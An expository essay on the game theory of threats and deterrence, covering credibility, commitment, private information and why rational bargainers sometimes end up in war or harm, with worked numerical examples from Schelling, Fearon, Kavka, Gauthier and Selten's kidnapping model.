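# Why rational deterrers sometimes carry out their threats

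## Threats, credibility and equilibrium

A threat is a declaration by one agent, the threatener, that it will harm another, the target, unless the target meets some condition. Governments threaten war, firms threaten to cut prices, and unions threaten to strike. A threat is a deterrent, and the threatener a deterrer, when the condition is that the target refrain from something. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, calls it compellence when the target must instead do something it otherwise would not.

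Economists and political scientists study threats mainly through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Wars and strikes happen even between parties who knew beforehand that fighting would be damaging. This is puzzling because when a threat works, the target gives way and the threatener avoids the losses of carrying it out, so one might expect agents who reason well to threaten each other often but never hurt each other.

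In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used "threat" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean a declaration that one will do something one would prefer not to do when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is only a warning in this sense, because the speaker would want to call them anyway. Telling the trespasser that one will shoot is a threat. The listener only needs to understand a warning, but has reason to doubt a threat because the speaker would prefer not to carry it out.

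### A threat in numbers

Suppose a threatener makes a demand of a target. The target moves first and either complies or refuses. If it complies, it loses 4, the threatener gains 4, and the game ends. If it refuses, the threatener either relents, which leaves both at 0, or carries out the threat, in which case the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 1. Both agents know these payoffs, and they will never meet again. The table lists the target's payoff first and the threatener's second.

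| | Threatener's plan: relent after a refusal | Threatener's plan: inflict the harm after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Target complies** | −4, 4 | −4, 4 |
| **Target refuses** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |

The columns are plans because a strategy, in game theory, specifies an action for every point at which an agent might have to move. This includes points that the agent's own strategy would keep it from reaching (Osborne 2004, *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*). So the threatener's strategy includes a response to refusal even if the target always complies.

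A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) gives the basic reason for taking the idea seriously. If everyone believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one agent would prefer to do something else, so the prediction would be wrong.

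Two of the four cells pass this test. In one, the target refuses and the threatener relents. The target would get −4 instead of 0 by complying, and the threatener would get −1 instead of 0 by inflicting the harm. In the other, the target complies because the threatener plans to inflict the harm if it refuses. The target loses 4 by complying but would lose 10 by refusing. The threatener gets 4 and would gain nothing by changing its plan, because the plan is not carried out when the target complies.

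The equilibrium in which the target complies is flawed because it rests on a plan that the threatener would drop if the target refused. Carrying out the harm would then lower the threatener's payoff by 1 and gain it nothing. Nash's condition does not exclude such plans, because a plan for dealing with refusal does not affect anyone's payoff as long as the target complies.

Game theorists therefore use a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some sequence of moves. The threat game can be solved by backward induction, which means settling the last decision first and working back to the start. The only subgame smaller than the whole begins after the target refuses. The threatener then relents, because relenting yields 0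 and carrying out the threat yields −1. The target foresees this and refuses, since it would get −4 by complying and gets 0 by refusing. So without some means of commitment, making the threat leaves the threatener no better or worse off.

Osborne defends the stricter condition by imagining that many agents play the game many times and that targets occasionally refuse by mistake or to see what happens. They would find that threateners relent, and targets would stop complying. The argument depends on the threatener losing something by carrying out the harm. If doing so reduced the threatener's payoff by 0 instead of 1, the threatener would be indifferent after a refusal, both equilibria would be subgame-perfect, and backward induction would no longer determine the target's choice.

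The same structure occurs in business. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, considers a monopolist who threatens a price war against any firm that enters the market. Once a rival has entered, the monopolist earns 50 by sharing the market and 0 by fighting, so it shares. The rival therefore earns 40 by entering and nothing by staying out, so it enters despite the threat.

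Rasmusen also distinguishes an equilibrium from its path. Events on the equilibrium path happen with positive probability when everyone plays the equilibrium, and all other events are off it. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium of the threat game, refusal and relenting are on the path and the harm is off it. Events off the path still matter because agents choose partly by considering what would follow if they acted differently. A threat can therefore govern a target's behaviour for years without the threatener ever acting on it.

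### What commitment changes

The outcome changes if the threatener can first visibly bind itself to inflict the harm if the target refuses. By backward induction, a bound threatener will not relent, so the target complies and gets −4 rather than −10. The threatener anticipates this and binds itself, because doing so yields 4 rather than 0. Compliance is now part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the harm is never inflicted.

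The binding need not be absolute. Schelling treated commitment as a penalty that an agent imposes on itself for failing to follow through. In this game, any penalty above 1 is enough, because relenting would then leave the threatener worse off than inflicting the harm. The target must also know about the commitment. Slantchev illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds an automatic retaliation device without telling the Americans.

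Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. If the threatener stood to lose 50 instead of 1 by inflicting the harm, it would need a much heavier penalty to bind itself, but once it had one, the target would still face a choice between −4 and −10 and would still comply. If the threatener cannot bind itself, its threat can fail even when the harm would hurt the target far more. Rasmusen shows this with nuisance suits, which plaintiffs bring only in the hope of a settlement. A plaintiff that expects to win less than it would spend on a trial will drop the case if the defendant refuses to settle, so the defendant can safely refuse even if a trial would cost it far more than the plaintiff. The plaintiff can change this by paying its lawyer in advance with no refund. A trial then costs it nothing further, so it will go to court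 if it has any chance of winning, and the defendant has good reason to settle.

A threat is credible when the target has good reason to believe the threatener would carry it out if its condition weren't met. A binding device can provide that reason by removing the option to relent or making relenting worse for the threatener, as when an army burns the bridges behind it or a government hands the decision to a commander with fewer scruples. Repeated dealings can also provide it, because a threatener with other targets later may benefit from showing that it follows through. The threatener's preferences can too, since some agents would rather punish a refusal at a loss to themselves than let it pass.

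Experiments on people give some evidence of such preferences. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept almost any offer, but people typically refuse unfair splits. The Effective Altruism Foundation's 2019 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, treats such a refusal as equivalent to carrying out the threat in a one-off threat game.

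### Credible threats and carried-out threats

Both versions of the game end without harm, but for opposite reasons. If the threatener cannot bind itself, the target doesn't believe the threat and refuses, and the threatener relents. If the threatener can bind itself, the target believes the threat and complies. Whether a threat is credible is therefore a separate question from whether the threatener ever carries it out. People often confuse the two, assuming either that an untested threat is empty or that a threat everyone believes will never lead to harm.

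The assumption that believed threats do no harm comes from Schelling's 1956 article *An Essay on Bargaining*. Schelling wrote of threats that the threatener has bound itself to carry out: "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." This is right for the game above, in which both agents know each other's payoffs, but it need not be right when they don't.

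The economist John Harsanyi developed the standard way to handle such ignorance. An agent that does not know another's payoffs must form beliefs about them, about the other's beliefs about its own payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by adding a lottery at the start of the game. The lottery assigns each agent a type, which is one possible version of that agent, with its own payoffs and knowledge. Each agent sees its own type, and everyone knows the odds. An agent's private information is what it knows about itself that the others do not. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every type of every agent does as well as it can expect to, given the odds and the others' strategies.

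Suppose that nine targets in ten would lose 4 by complying, as before, that one in ten would lose 12, and that the threatener cannot tell them apart. If it binds itself, the targets that would lose 4 comply and those that would lose 12 refuse, because the harm of 10 is the smaller loss. The threatener can expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5, which is much better than 0, so it binds itself and inflicts the harm one time in ten. The harm is therefore on the equilibrium path, even though every target believes the threat completely and nobody miscalculates.

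Harm can also follow a threat that the target has good reason to doubt. Suppose again that complying would cost the target 4, the harm would cost it 10, and the threatener cannot bind itself. Suppose also that three in ten threateners are vengeful and would gain 1 from inflicting the harm instead of losing 1. Complying makes sense for the target only if it thinks the chance of harm is above two in five, because at that chance refusing also costs 4 on average. At three in ten, refusing costs only 3 on average, so the target refuses, and three times in ten it suffers the harm.

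### Why harm is a puzzle at all

When the bound threatener harms the target that would have lost 12 by complying, the target ends at −10 and the threatener at −1. If the threatener had been free to relent, both would have ended at 0. They could also have settled on a payment. The target would rather pay anything below 10 than suffer the harm, and the threatener would accept any payment, or even pay the target a little less than 1 to get out of its commitment. The settlements that both prefer to the harm therefore cover a range of 11, the sum of their losses from the harm. Even a vengeful threatener would prefer a payment above 1 to revenge.

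The political scientist James Fearon made this the central question about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Imagine two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both states therefore prefer any division that gives each more than $30 to fighting. In general, let *p* be the probability that state A would win, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of what is at stake. A will accept any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will concede any share below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The settlements between these limits, which both states prefer to war, form the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it grows as war becomes more destructive.

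Showing that a war was worthwhile for the side that started it, or even for both sides, therefore does not explain why it happened. Fearon objected to much earlier scholarship on this ground. As long as fighting harms both sides, they would have done better to reach the same result without it, and an explanation has to include what stopped them. Powell (2006) calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war. Fighting destroys part of the pie, so some division of the undamaged pie would usually have left each side with more.

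Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. There is one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently; neither side prefers a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value; and the parties can divide what they are fighting over. The last assumption looks the weakest, since two claimants cannot both sit on one throne. Fearon replied that states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, or take turns, although he conceded that probably nobody before the Franco-Prussian War proposed that the rival candidates for the Spanish crown alternate. He put more weight on two other obstacles to a settlement. One is private information that its holder has reason to misrepresent. The other is the commitment problem, in which a settlement that all prefer to conflict fails because someone could not be trusted to keep to it.

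Private information is already an obstacle in the threat game with two types of target. The threatener would have done better to demand less from the reluctant target, but it did not know which type it was facing. Asking the target how much it would lose by complying would not have helped, because a target that would lose only 4 has an incentive to say 12.

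## The case that rational agents rarely carry out threats

If the threatener could see how much each target stood to lose, the harm in that example would disappear. It would commit to threats only against the nine in ten targets that would comply. Many theorists have thought that rational agents would generally behave much like this, and so would seldom or never carry out a threat. This view was popular among Cold War scholars of nuclear deterrence. According to Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, they thought rational opponents were so unlikely to fight that the greatest danger was accidental war.

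Some of these theorists modelled the superpowers with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Each driver would most like to keep going while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. A driver who expects the other to keep going does better to swerve, so if each driver settles on one course of action, no Nash equilibrium ends in a crash. Zagare points out that choosing Chicken as the model builds in this conclusion. Crashes can also happen in equilibrium if the drivers choose at random. For example, a driver might get 1 by keeping going while the other swerves, −1 by swerving while the other keeps going, 0 if both swerve and −10 in a crash. If each driver keeps going one time in ten, both choices yield −0.1 on average, so neither driver can gain by changing strategy, and they crash one time in a hundred. There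 are better arguments that rational agents rarely carry out threats, and the oldest concerns what a deterrer could gain by following through.

### Retaliation after deterrence has failed

A deterrer threatens harm to prevent an act. If the target does it anyway, the harm comes too late to prevent it, so retaliation serves no useful purpose, as Kroon (1996) observes in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*. In the threat game, the threatener would then be choosing between payoffs of 0 and −1.

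A rational deterrer may still want to intend to retaliate, because the intention may be what deters the target. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, by the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), imagines a nation whose only reliable defence against a nuclear attack is the threat to strike back. The threat will almost certainly work if the nation means it, but spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people. Kavka concluded that the nation would be right to form the intention and wrong to act on it. He was writing mainly about morality, but the same reasoning applies to self-interest, as in his example of a small country that can deter a larger one by being disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal.

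It can be rational to intend to carry out a threat but irrational to carry it out, because an intention can have effects of its own. People usually intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results. A deterrer wants the intention for its effect on the target and may have no wish to act on it.

An agent can have good reason to form an intention and still be unable to form it. Kavka later illustrated this difficulty with his toxin puzzle. A wealthy scholar will pay a million dollars into someone's account at midnight if he believes that the person sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day's illness, and the person keeps the money whether or not they drink it. The person knows the night before that they will have no reason to drink the toxin by morning, so it is hard to see how they could sincerely intend to. Kavka thought his nation would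 have the same trouble, and would have to hand the decision to vengeful people or to a machine, or make itself vengeful.

David Gauthier accepted that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, but in a 1984 article he used this premise to reach the opposite conclusion, that retaliating is rational. As MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, intending to retaliate is rational because it is the best way to avoid an attack, so retaliating must be rational too. This changes the usual test of a rational act. According to Parfit (2001), Gauthier counts an act as rational if it results from a disposition that it was best for the agent to have, even if the act itself does the agent no good. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, argued similarly that someone who makes a morally legitimate threat needs no separate moral justification for carrying it out.

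The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka. He argued that intending to retaliate and retaliating are different acts, so one can consistently approve of the first and reject the second. Mark Vorobej, whose objection MacIntosh reports, started from Gauthier's own premise that an agent should act on the best disposition to have. A retaliatory disposition is best before an attack, but afterward deterrence is no longer possible and the best disposition is one that avoids further harm. The agent should therefore switch dispositions and not retaliate. Gauthier could answer that an agent known to switch would never have deterred anyone. MacIntosh replied that this is only a reason to have been a different kind of agent before the attack.

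Gauthier later gave up much of his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he compared threats with assurances, such as a farmer's assurance that he will help with a neighbour's harvest if the neighbour first helps with his. Once helped, the farmer would do better to break his word, but if he keeps it, he still does better than if he had never given it and had harvested alone. Someone who drinks the toxin is likewise ill for a day but a million dollars richer. Gauthier thought it rational to follow through in both cases.

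A failed threat is different. By inflicting the harm, the threatener gets −1, whereas it would get 0 by relenting and would have had 0 if it had never made the threat. The threat may have looked worthwhile beforehand, but once it fails, the threatener knows that making it was a mistake. Gauthier now thought that a rational agent could not disregard this, and so could not sincerely make a one-off threat of this kind either.

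Gauthier made an exception for policies. A firm that retaliates against every rival that cuts prices may lose by retaliating in one case and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. With the payoffs of the threat game, a threatener that gained 4 from each of nine targets and lost 1 by harming a tenth would be 35 ahead, so under Gauthier's theory it should follow through. If it lost 50 by harming the tenth, it would be 14 behind, and it should relent. A rational agent therefore cannot sincerely make what Gauthier called an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the threatener if it failed. He also suspected that policies of threatening are worthwhile only against targets that are less than rational, since rational ones might adopt a policy of resistance. "In a world of fully rational persons," he wrote, "threats might prove altogether irrational."

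All this applies to an agent that can decide again after its threat has failed, which an agent that has bound itself cannot do. Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's 1984 calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment ensures that the retaliator will follow through. Lewis accepted that the intention an agent ought to form may lead it to retaliate when it ought not to. MacIntosh went further, arguing that a deterrer in Kavka's situation should change its preferences so that it wants to retaliate, which would make retaliating rational by the ordinary test. Lewis also noted that the paradox arises only if retaliation would serve no further end. A deterrer that has staked its reputation on a threat may gain a good deal by carrying it out.

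The pointlessness of retaliation therefore does more to make threats hard to believe than to make harm rare. A deterrer that can make its threat credible by committing itself to carry it out often has good reason to do so, and it will then inflict the harm if the target refuses. To show that this would seldom happen, one has to show that the deterrer would have foreseen the refusal.

### Predicting the target's answer

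Baumann's *Research priorities for preventing threats*, a list of open questions about extortion and escalating conflict, asks whether agents that could predict each other perfectly would ever have reason to carry out a threat. A footnote gives an argument that they would not: a threatener that predicts the target will give in will not have to carry out the threat, and one that predicts the target will refuse does not make it.

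This argument covers threateners that bind themselves. In the example with nine compliant targets in ten, a threatener that cannot tell which targets are compliant binds itself against all of them and can expect 3.5 from each. If it could predict their answers, it would threaten only the compliant ones, expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 per target and harm nobody. It would therefore choose to predict, but the gain is only 0.1 per target. If predicting reduced its payoff by more than that, the threatener would do better to threaten everyone and harm one target in ten.

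The prediction also has to be very accurate. The threatener gains 4 if the target complies and loses 1 if it carries out the threat, so it will refrain from threatening only if it is more than 80% sure that the target will refuse. Suppose it has a test that identifies each type of target correctly 90% of the time. Among a hundred targets, ten of which would refuse, the test will flag nine of those ten as refusers, but it will also flag nine of the ninety that would comply. A flagged target is therefore only 50% likely to refuse. The threatener will threaten the flagged targets as well, and the harm will be as frequent as it was without the test. In this population, the test changes the threatener's behaviour only if it is right more than about 97% of the time.

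A reader's comment under Baumann's post raises the different problem that a threatener may choose not to predict the target's answer. If the target knows the threatener will predict its answer, it can commit to refusing. The threatener then foresees the refusal and makes no threat, so the target gets 0 instead of losing 4. But if the threatener commits to its threat without predicting the answer, a commitment to refuse can't deter it. The target would lose 10 by refusing, so it complies, and the threatener gains 4.

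The commenter added that a target can likewise commit itself to refusing without looking at what the threatener has done. If both agents commit this way, the threatener inflicts the harm, and they end up at −10 and −1. The ability to predict another agent, even by reading its source code, can therefore prevent this outcome only if at least one of them uses it before making its own commitment.

### Settlements that both sides prefer to fighting

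A threatener that foresees refusal can also ask for less, and Fearon shows that some smaller demand would nearly always leave both sides better off than a fight. This holds even when one side is much stronger. Suppose that state A would win a war with probability 0.7, and that the war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15 of what is at stake. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 to B. Both do better than war if A gets more than 0.6 and B gets more than 0.15, so the bargaining range is any share for A between 0.6 and 0.85. If they settle on 0.7 for A, each gets the share it could expect to win by fighting and saves the cost of the war.

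The limits of 0.6 and 0.85 are *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both change by the same amount as *p*, so a shift in military strength moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.95.

A threat to attack then brings A a concession instead of a war. If A holds less than 0.6 at present, it would rather fight than leave things as they are, so its threat is credible. Suppose A can make one final demand and knows that B would concede up to 0.85 rather than fight. A will ask for slightly less than 0.85, and B will agree. If A asked for 0.9, B would fight, and A would end up with only 0.6 on average.

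Optimism about victory can eliminate the bargaining range. If each of the two states dividing $100 were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division could satisfy both. But Fearon, following Harsanyi, held that rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate of the odds. They can disagree about the odds only if at least one knows something the other does not.

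He also gave examples of how parties can divide what seems indivisible. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting. He noted that President McKinley looked into buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it. The United States still went to war with Spain that year, which shows that the parties could fail to reach a bargain even when one was conceivable.

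### Selten's kidnapper

Fearon's argument shows that a settlement exists, but not how the parties would reach it. The economist Reinhard Selten (1976), in *Simple Game Model of Kidnapping*, analyzed a case in which one side makes a demand, the other makes an offer, and the hostage's life depends on the gap between the two. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate his model in full before extending it.

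A kidnapper takes a hostage and demands a ransom *D*. The family offers an amount *C*, which may be anything from 0 to *D*. The kidnapper may then kill the hostage in anger, with probability

α = *a*(1 − *C*/*D*),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If the family offers everything the kidnapper asked for, this probability is 0. If it offers nothing, it is *a*. A kidnapper who does not kill in anger makes a calculated choice between killing the hostage and releasing the hostage for *C*. The police catch the kidnapper with probability *q* in either case. If they do so after a release, the family gets its money back. The hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing an amount *W*.

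Backward induction starts with the kidnapper's calculated choice between releasing and killing the hostage. If he releases the hostage, he keeps the ransom unless the police catch him. Killing gains him nothing, and his punishment if caught is at least as severe as for releasing the hostage. He therefore never kills by calculation, so the family need only fear that he will kill in anger, which is enough to make the threat credible. The family would face the same choice if a machine killed the hostage with the same probabilities.

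The family chooses the offer that minimises its expected loss,

α*W* + (1 − α)(1 − *q*)*C*.

Let *a* be 0.5, *W* be 900 and *q* be 0.25. If the kidnapper demands 400, the family's expected loss is 0.75 × 400 = 300 if it pays in full, 337.5 if it offers 200, which leaves a 25% chance of death, and 450 if it offers nothing. The family therefore pays in full. If the kidnapper demands 600, paying in full and offering nothing both give an expected loss of 450. The family does best by offering 300, which lowers its expected loss to about 394 and leaves a 25% chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage.

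For a demand *D* between 400 and 1,200, the family's best offer is 600 − *D*/2, which falls as the kidnapper demands more. Each unit of ransom reduces the chance of death by less when the demand is larger, because that chance depends on the fraction of the demand that the family meets.

| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance that the hostage dies | Ransom the kidnapper can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
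| 200 | 200 | 0% | 150 |
| 400 | 400 | 0% | 300 |
| 600 | 300 | 25% | 169 |
| 800 | 200 | 37.5% | 94 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The kidnapper's best demand is therefore 400, the most that the family will pay in full. The general formula is *aW*/((1 + *a*)(1 − *q*)). In equilibrium the kidnapper demands this amount, the family pays it and the hostage goes free. He earns 300 on average and never carries out his threat.

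Whether he kidnaps anyone depends on the punishment. If he loses *X* when caught after a release, kidnapping is worthwhile as long as *aW*/(1 + *a*) is greater than *qX*, which here means *X* is below 1,200. If better policing raised *q* from 0.25 to 0.5, the best demand would rise from 400 to 600, because the family would be more likely to get its money back and so would be willing to pay more. The kidnapper would still keep 300 on average, but he would face twice the risk of punishment, so kidnapping would be worthwhile only if *X* were below 600.

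Selten's assumption that the police are equally likely to catch the kidnapper whether he kills or releases the hostage is doubtful, since they may search harder for a murderer. Iqbal and colleagues allow the two probabilities to differ. If the police are more likely to catch a kidnapper who has killed, releasing the hostage remains his best choice, and he still demands the largest ransom the family will pay in full. If they are more likely to catch one who has released the hostage, perhaps because a freed hostage can describe him, killing may become his best choice whatever the ransom, because it helps him avoid capture. A family that knew this would have no reason to pay.

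### What the result assumes

These arguments fit together. Suppose a threatener has bound itself to its threat and knows what the target would lose by complying and by refusing. If compliance is the smaller loss, the target complies. If it is the larger, the threatener foresees this and either asks for less or makes no threat. A credible threat combined with complete information therefore never leads to harm in equilibrium. The result depends on several assumptions, some of them easy to overlook:

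- The threatener knows the target's losses. If Selten's kidnapper believed that *W* was 1,350 when it was really 900, he would demand 600 and kill the hostage one time in four.
- The target knows how likely the threatener is to follow through. In the example where three threateners in ten were vengeful, the target reasonably took the risk and sometimes suffered for it.
- The threatener can adjust its demand to what the target will accept. If the stakes are indivisible and nobody can make up the difference with money or other concessions, there may be no such demand.
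- Each side can trust the other to keep to a settlement. The family pays because it expects the kidnapper to release the hostage, and B has little reason to concede 0.85 if A will use its gains to come back for the rest.
- The agents do not both bind themselves blindly. Whoever commits second has to see what the other has done and be able to respond to it.
- The threatener can tell whether the target has complied. A target that complies can still suffer the harm if the threatener mistakenly believes that it has not.
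- No later target is watching. If one is, the threatener may gain more from the example it sets than it loses by inflicting the harm.
- Nobody prefers the fight for its own sake or enjoys the gamble. Fearon thought few state leaders had wanted to gamble in this way, with Hitler as a possible exception.

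## Private information: demanding more at the risk of refusal

A threatener seldom knows exactly how much a target would give up to avoid the harm, so it must guess how much to demand. A larger demand brings in more from each target that complies, but fewer comply, and a threatener that has committed itself to carrying out its threat must then harm the rest. It could remove the risk by asking for so little that any target would agree, but it can often expect to do better by asking for more. Slantchev and Tarar (2011) call this the risk-return trade-off in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* and count it among the most widely accepted rationalist explanations of war.

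### How much to demand

In a simple example of this trade-off, the target would lose an amount *v*, between *L* and 1, if the threatener carried out its threat. The target knows *v*, but the threatener knows only that all values in this range are equally likely. The threatener makes a single demand, *d*, and binds itself to inflict the harm if the target refuses. The threatener would lose 0.2 by inflicting it. The target complies if *d* is no greater than *v*.

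For any demand between *L* and 1, the chance that the target complies is (1 − *d*)/(1 − *L*), and the chance that it refuses is (*d* − *L*)/(1 − *L*). The threatener's expected payoff is therefore

[*d*(1 − *d*) − 0.2(*d* − *L*)]/(1 − *L*).

Suppose the threatener raises its demand *d* slightly. It gains the increase from every target that still complies, whose number is proportional to 1 − *d*. But it loses the targets that were only just willing to comply. Each of them would have given it *d* and now leaves it with a loss of 0.2, so the threatener is worse off by *d* + 0.2. The gain and the loss balance when 1 − *d* = *d* + 0.2, which gives *d* = 0.4. If *L* is above 0.4, the threatener does best to demand *L*, which no target refuses. Otherwise it does best to demand 0.4.

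| Smallest possible loss from the harm (*L*) | Best demand | Chance that the threatener inflicts the harm | Threatener's expected payoff | Payoff from demanding only *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 14% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When *L* is 0, the threatener harms four targets in ten, even though they all believe the threat. When *L* is 0.3, it could demand 0.3 and be sure of getting it. It demands 0.4 instead, which raises its expected payoff by only about 0.014, and one target in seven is harmed as a result. When *L* is 0.4, the threatener is still very unsure how much the target would lose, which could be anything from 0.4 to 1. But it can now get enough without risk that demanding more is no longer worthwhile, so it harms nobody.

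So private information leads to harm only if the uncertainty is wide enough. In this example, harm can occur only if the least vulnerable target would lose less than 40% as much as the most vulnerable one. The threshold depends on what the threatener would lose by following through. If that loss is *k* instead of 0.2, the best demand is the larger of *L* and (1 − *k*)/2. With *L* at 0, a threatener that loses nothing by following through will inflict the harm half the time, one that loses 0.6 will inflict it a fifth of the time, and one that loses 1 or more will never risk a refusal.

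The target of a threat can face the same trade-off when it does not know how strong the threatener is. In Slantchev and Tarar's basic model, a state satisfied with the current division of some territory makes a final offer to a dissatisfied state, which either accepts or goes to war. Suppose each side loses 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting, and the dissatisfied state would win with probability 0.75 if strong and 0.25 if weak. It then accepts any offer of at least 0.65 if strong and at least 0.15 if weak. The satisfied state can keep 0.35 for certain by offering 0.65. If it offers 0.15, it keeps 0.85 against a weak opponent but fights a strong one, and that war is worth only 0.15 to it. If the two types are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.5 on average, so the satisfied state makes that offer and ends up at war half the time. It would offer 0.65 only if it thought the chance of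 a strong opponent was above about 71%.

War can occur even when the two types differ very little, but it is then rare. If the strong type would win with probability 0.51 and the weak type with probability 0.49, the low offer is worthwhile only when the chance of facing a strong opponent is below about 9%, so the chance of war is also below about 9%.

### Why the target cannot simply say what it would bear

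The threatener cannot learn how much the target would lose from the threatened harm just by asking, because the target has reason to lie, as in the earlier threat game. Suppose that *L* is 0 and that the threatener would believe the target's answer and demand no more than that. A target that would lose 0.1 would answer 0.1 or less. A target that would lose 0.9 would give the same answer, because it would then pay 0.1 or less instead of 0.4. The threatener therefore learns nothing from the answer and demands 0.4 as before. The target that would lose only 0.1 refuses and suffers the harm, although both sides would have preferred a payment of 0.05.

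Fearon reached the same conclusion about states. In his model, one state chooses how much disputed territory to seize, and the other accepts the loss or fights. He then allowed the second state to announce beforehand which interests it would fight for. If the announcement does not itself affect either state's payoffs, and the first state does not choose at random, the first state takes the same amount whatever the second announces, and war is as likely as if the second had kept silent. If a tough announcement reduced the seizure, the second state would make one even if it would never fight.

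Both sides would gain by correcting each other's mistakes and avoiding a war. But each also wants the best terms it can get, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight.

A state can make its statements more believable by doing something a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance, or taking a public position that would hurt its leaders politically if they backed down. But such actions often distinguish determined states from bluffers because they create a real danger of war, which determined states fear less. Fearon therefore concluded that such signals do not generally remove the risk of war through miscalculation and may even increase it.

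A true warning is easy to dismiss if a bluffing state could just as easily have issued it. In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia.

In Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, the private information was about military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Russian leaders did not want a war in Asia, but they expected Japan to settle for less because they thought it was weaker, and in 1903 they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the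 region, and they knew better than the Russians how far a decade of reform and training had improved their own army.

According to Fearon, almost all historians who have studied the case closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had also compromised. The Russians might have offered more if they had judged Japan's strength more accurately. But they had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about its army, and Japan would have hurt its chances of winning by explaining how it planned to win. So even an agent that could prove its strength may have reason to hide it, which limits how much verifiable disclosure can help.

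### When no procedure can guarantee peace

In these models one side makes a single demand or offer, so perhaps a better procedure, with more rounds of offers or a mediator, would prevent the harm. Economists first answered a similar question about trade, where a seller and a buyer each know privately what a good is worth to them, and either might value it more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if both can walk away and no outsider adds money, no bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the good more. The seller has reason to overstate the good's value, and the buyer has reason to understate it. To make honesty worthwhile, a procedure that ensured these trades would have to give the two of them more in total than the whole benefit from trading.

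Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, connect this theorem to war with an example. Country A is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.75 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.25 chance. Only A knows which. To be sure of peace, country B must offer enough to satisfy a strong A, at least 0.75 minus A's cost of war. If A is weak, it will claim to be strong and take the same offer. If war costs each side 0.05, B keeps at most 0.3 by making that offer but can expect 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from fighting. B therefore does better to fight, even though there is a settlement both countries would prefer to war whether A is strong or weak.

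A buyer and a seller may have nothing to gain from trading, but both sides in a dispute know that fighting is wasteful and that some settlement would be better for both. In the standard model of trade, private information stops being an obstacle to agreement when both sides know for certain that trading would benefit them. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) found that whether the same is true of disputes depends on what the private information is about.

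Suppose first that both sides know the odds of victory, but each knows only its own cost of fighting. An arbitrator can then propose dividing the stakes according to the odds. If A would win with probability 0.7, it gets 0.7 of the stakes. War would give it 0.7 minus its costs, so it accepts, however small those costs are, and so does B. Fey and Ramsay proved that any procedure that always keeps the peace must, like this one, give a country the same share on average whatever its costs. If a country got more when its costs were low, it could pretend they were low when they were high, without any danger of having to fight. A country can therefore profit from its resolve only where there is some chance of war.

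The threatener in the first illustration also has a peaceful option when *L* is 0.3, which is to demand 0.3. It inflicts harm only because it prefers to demand more and risk refusal.

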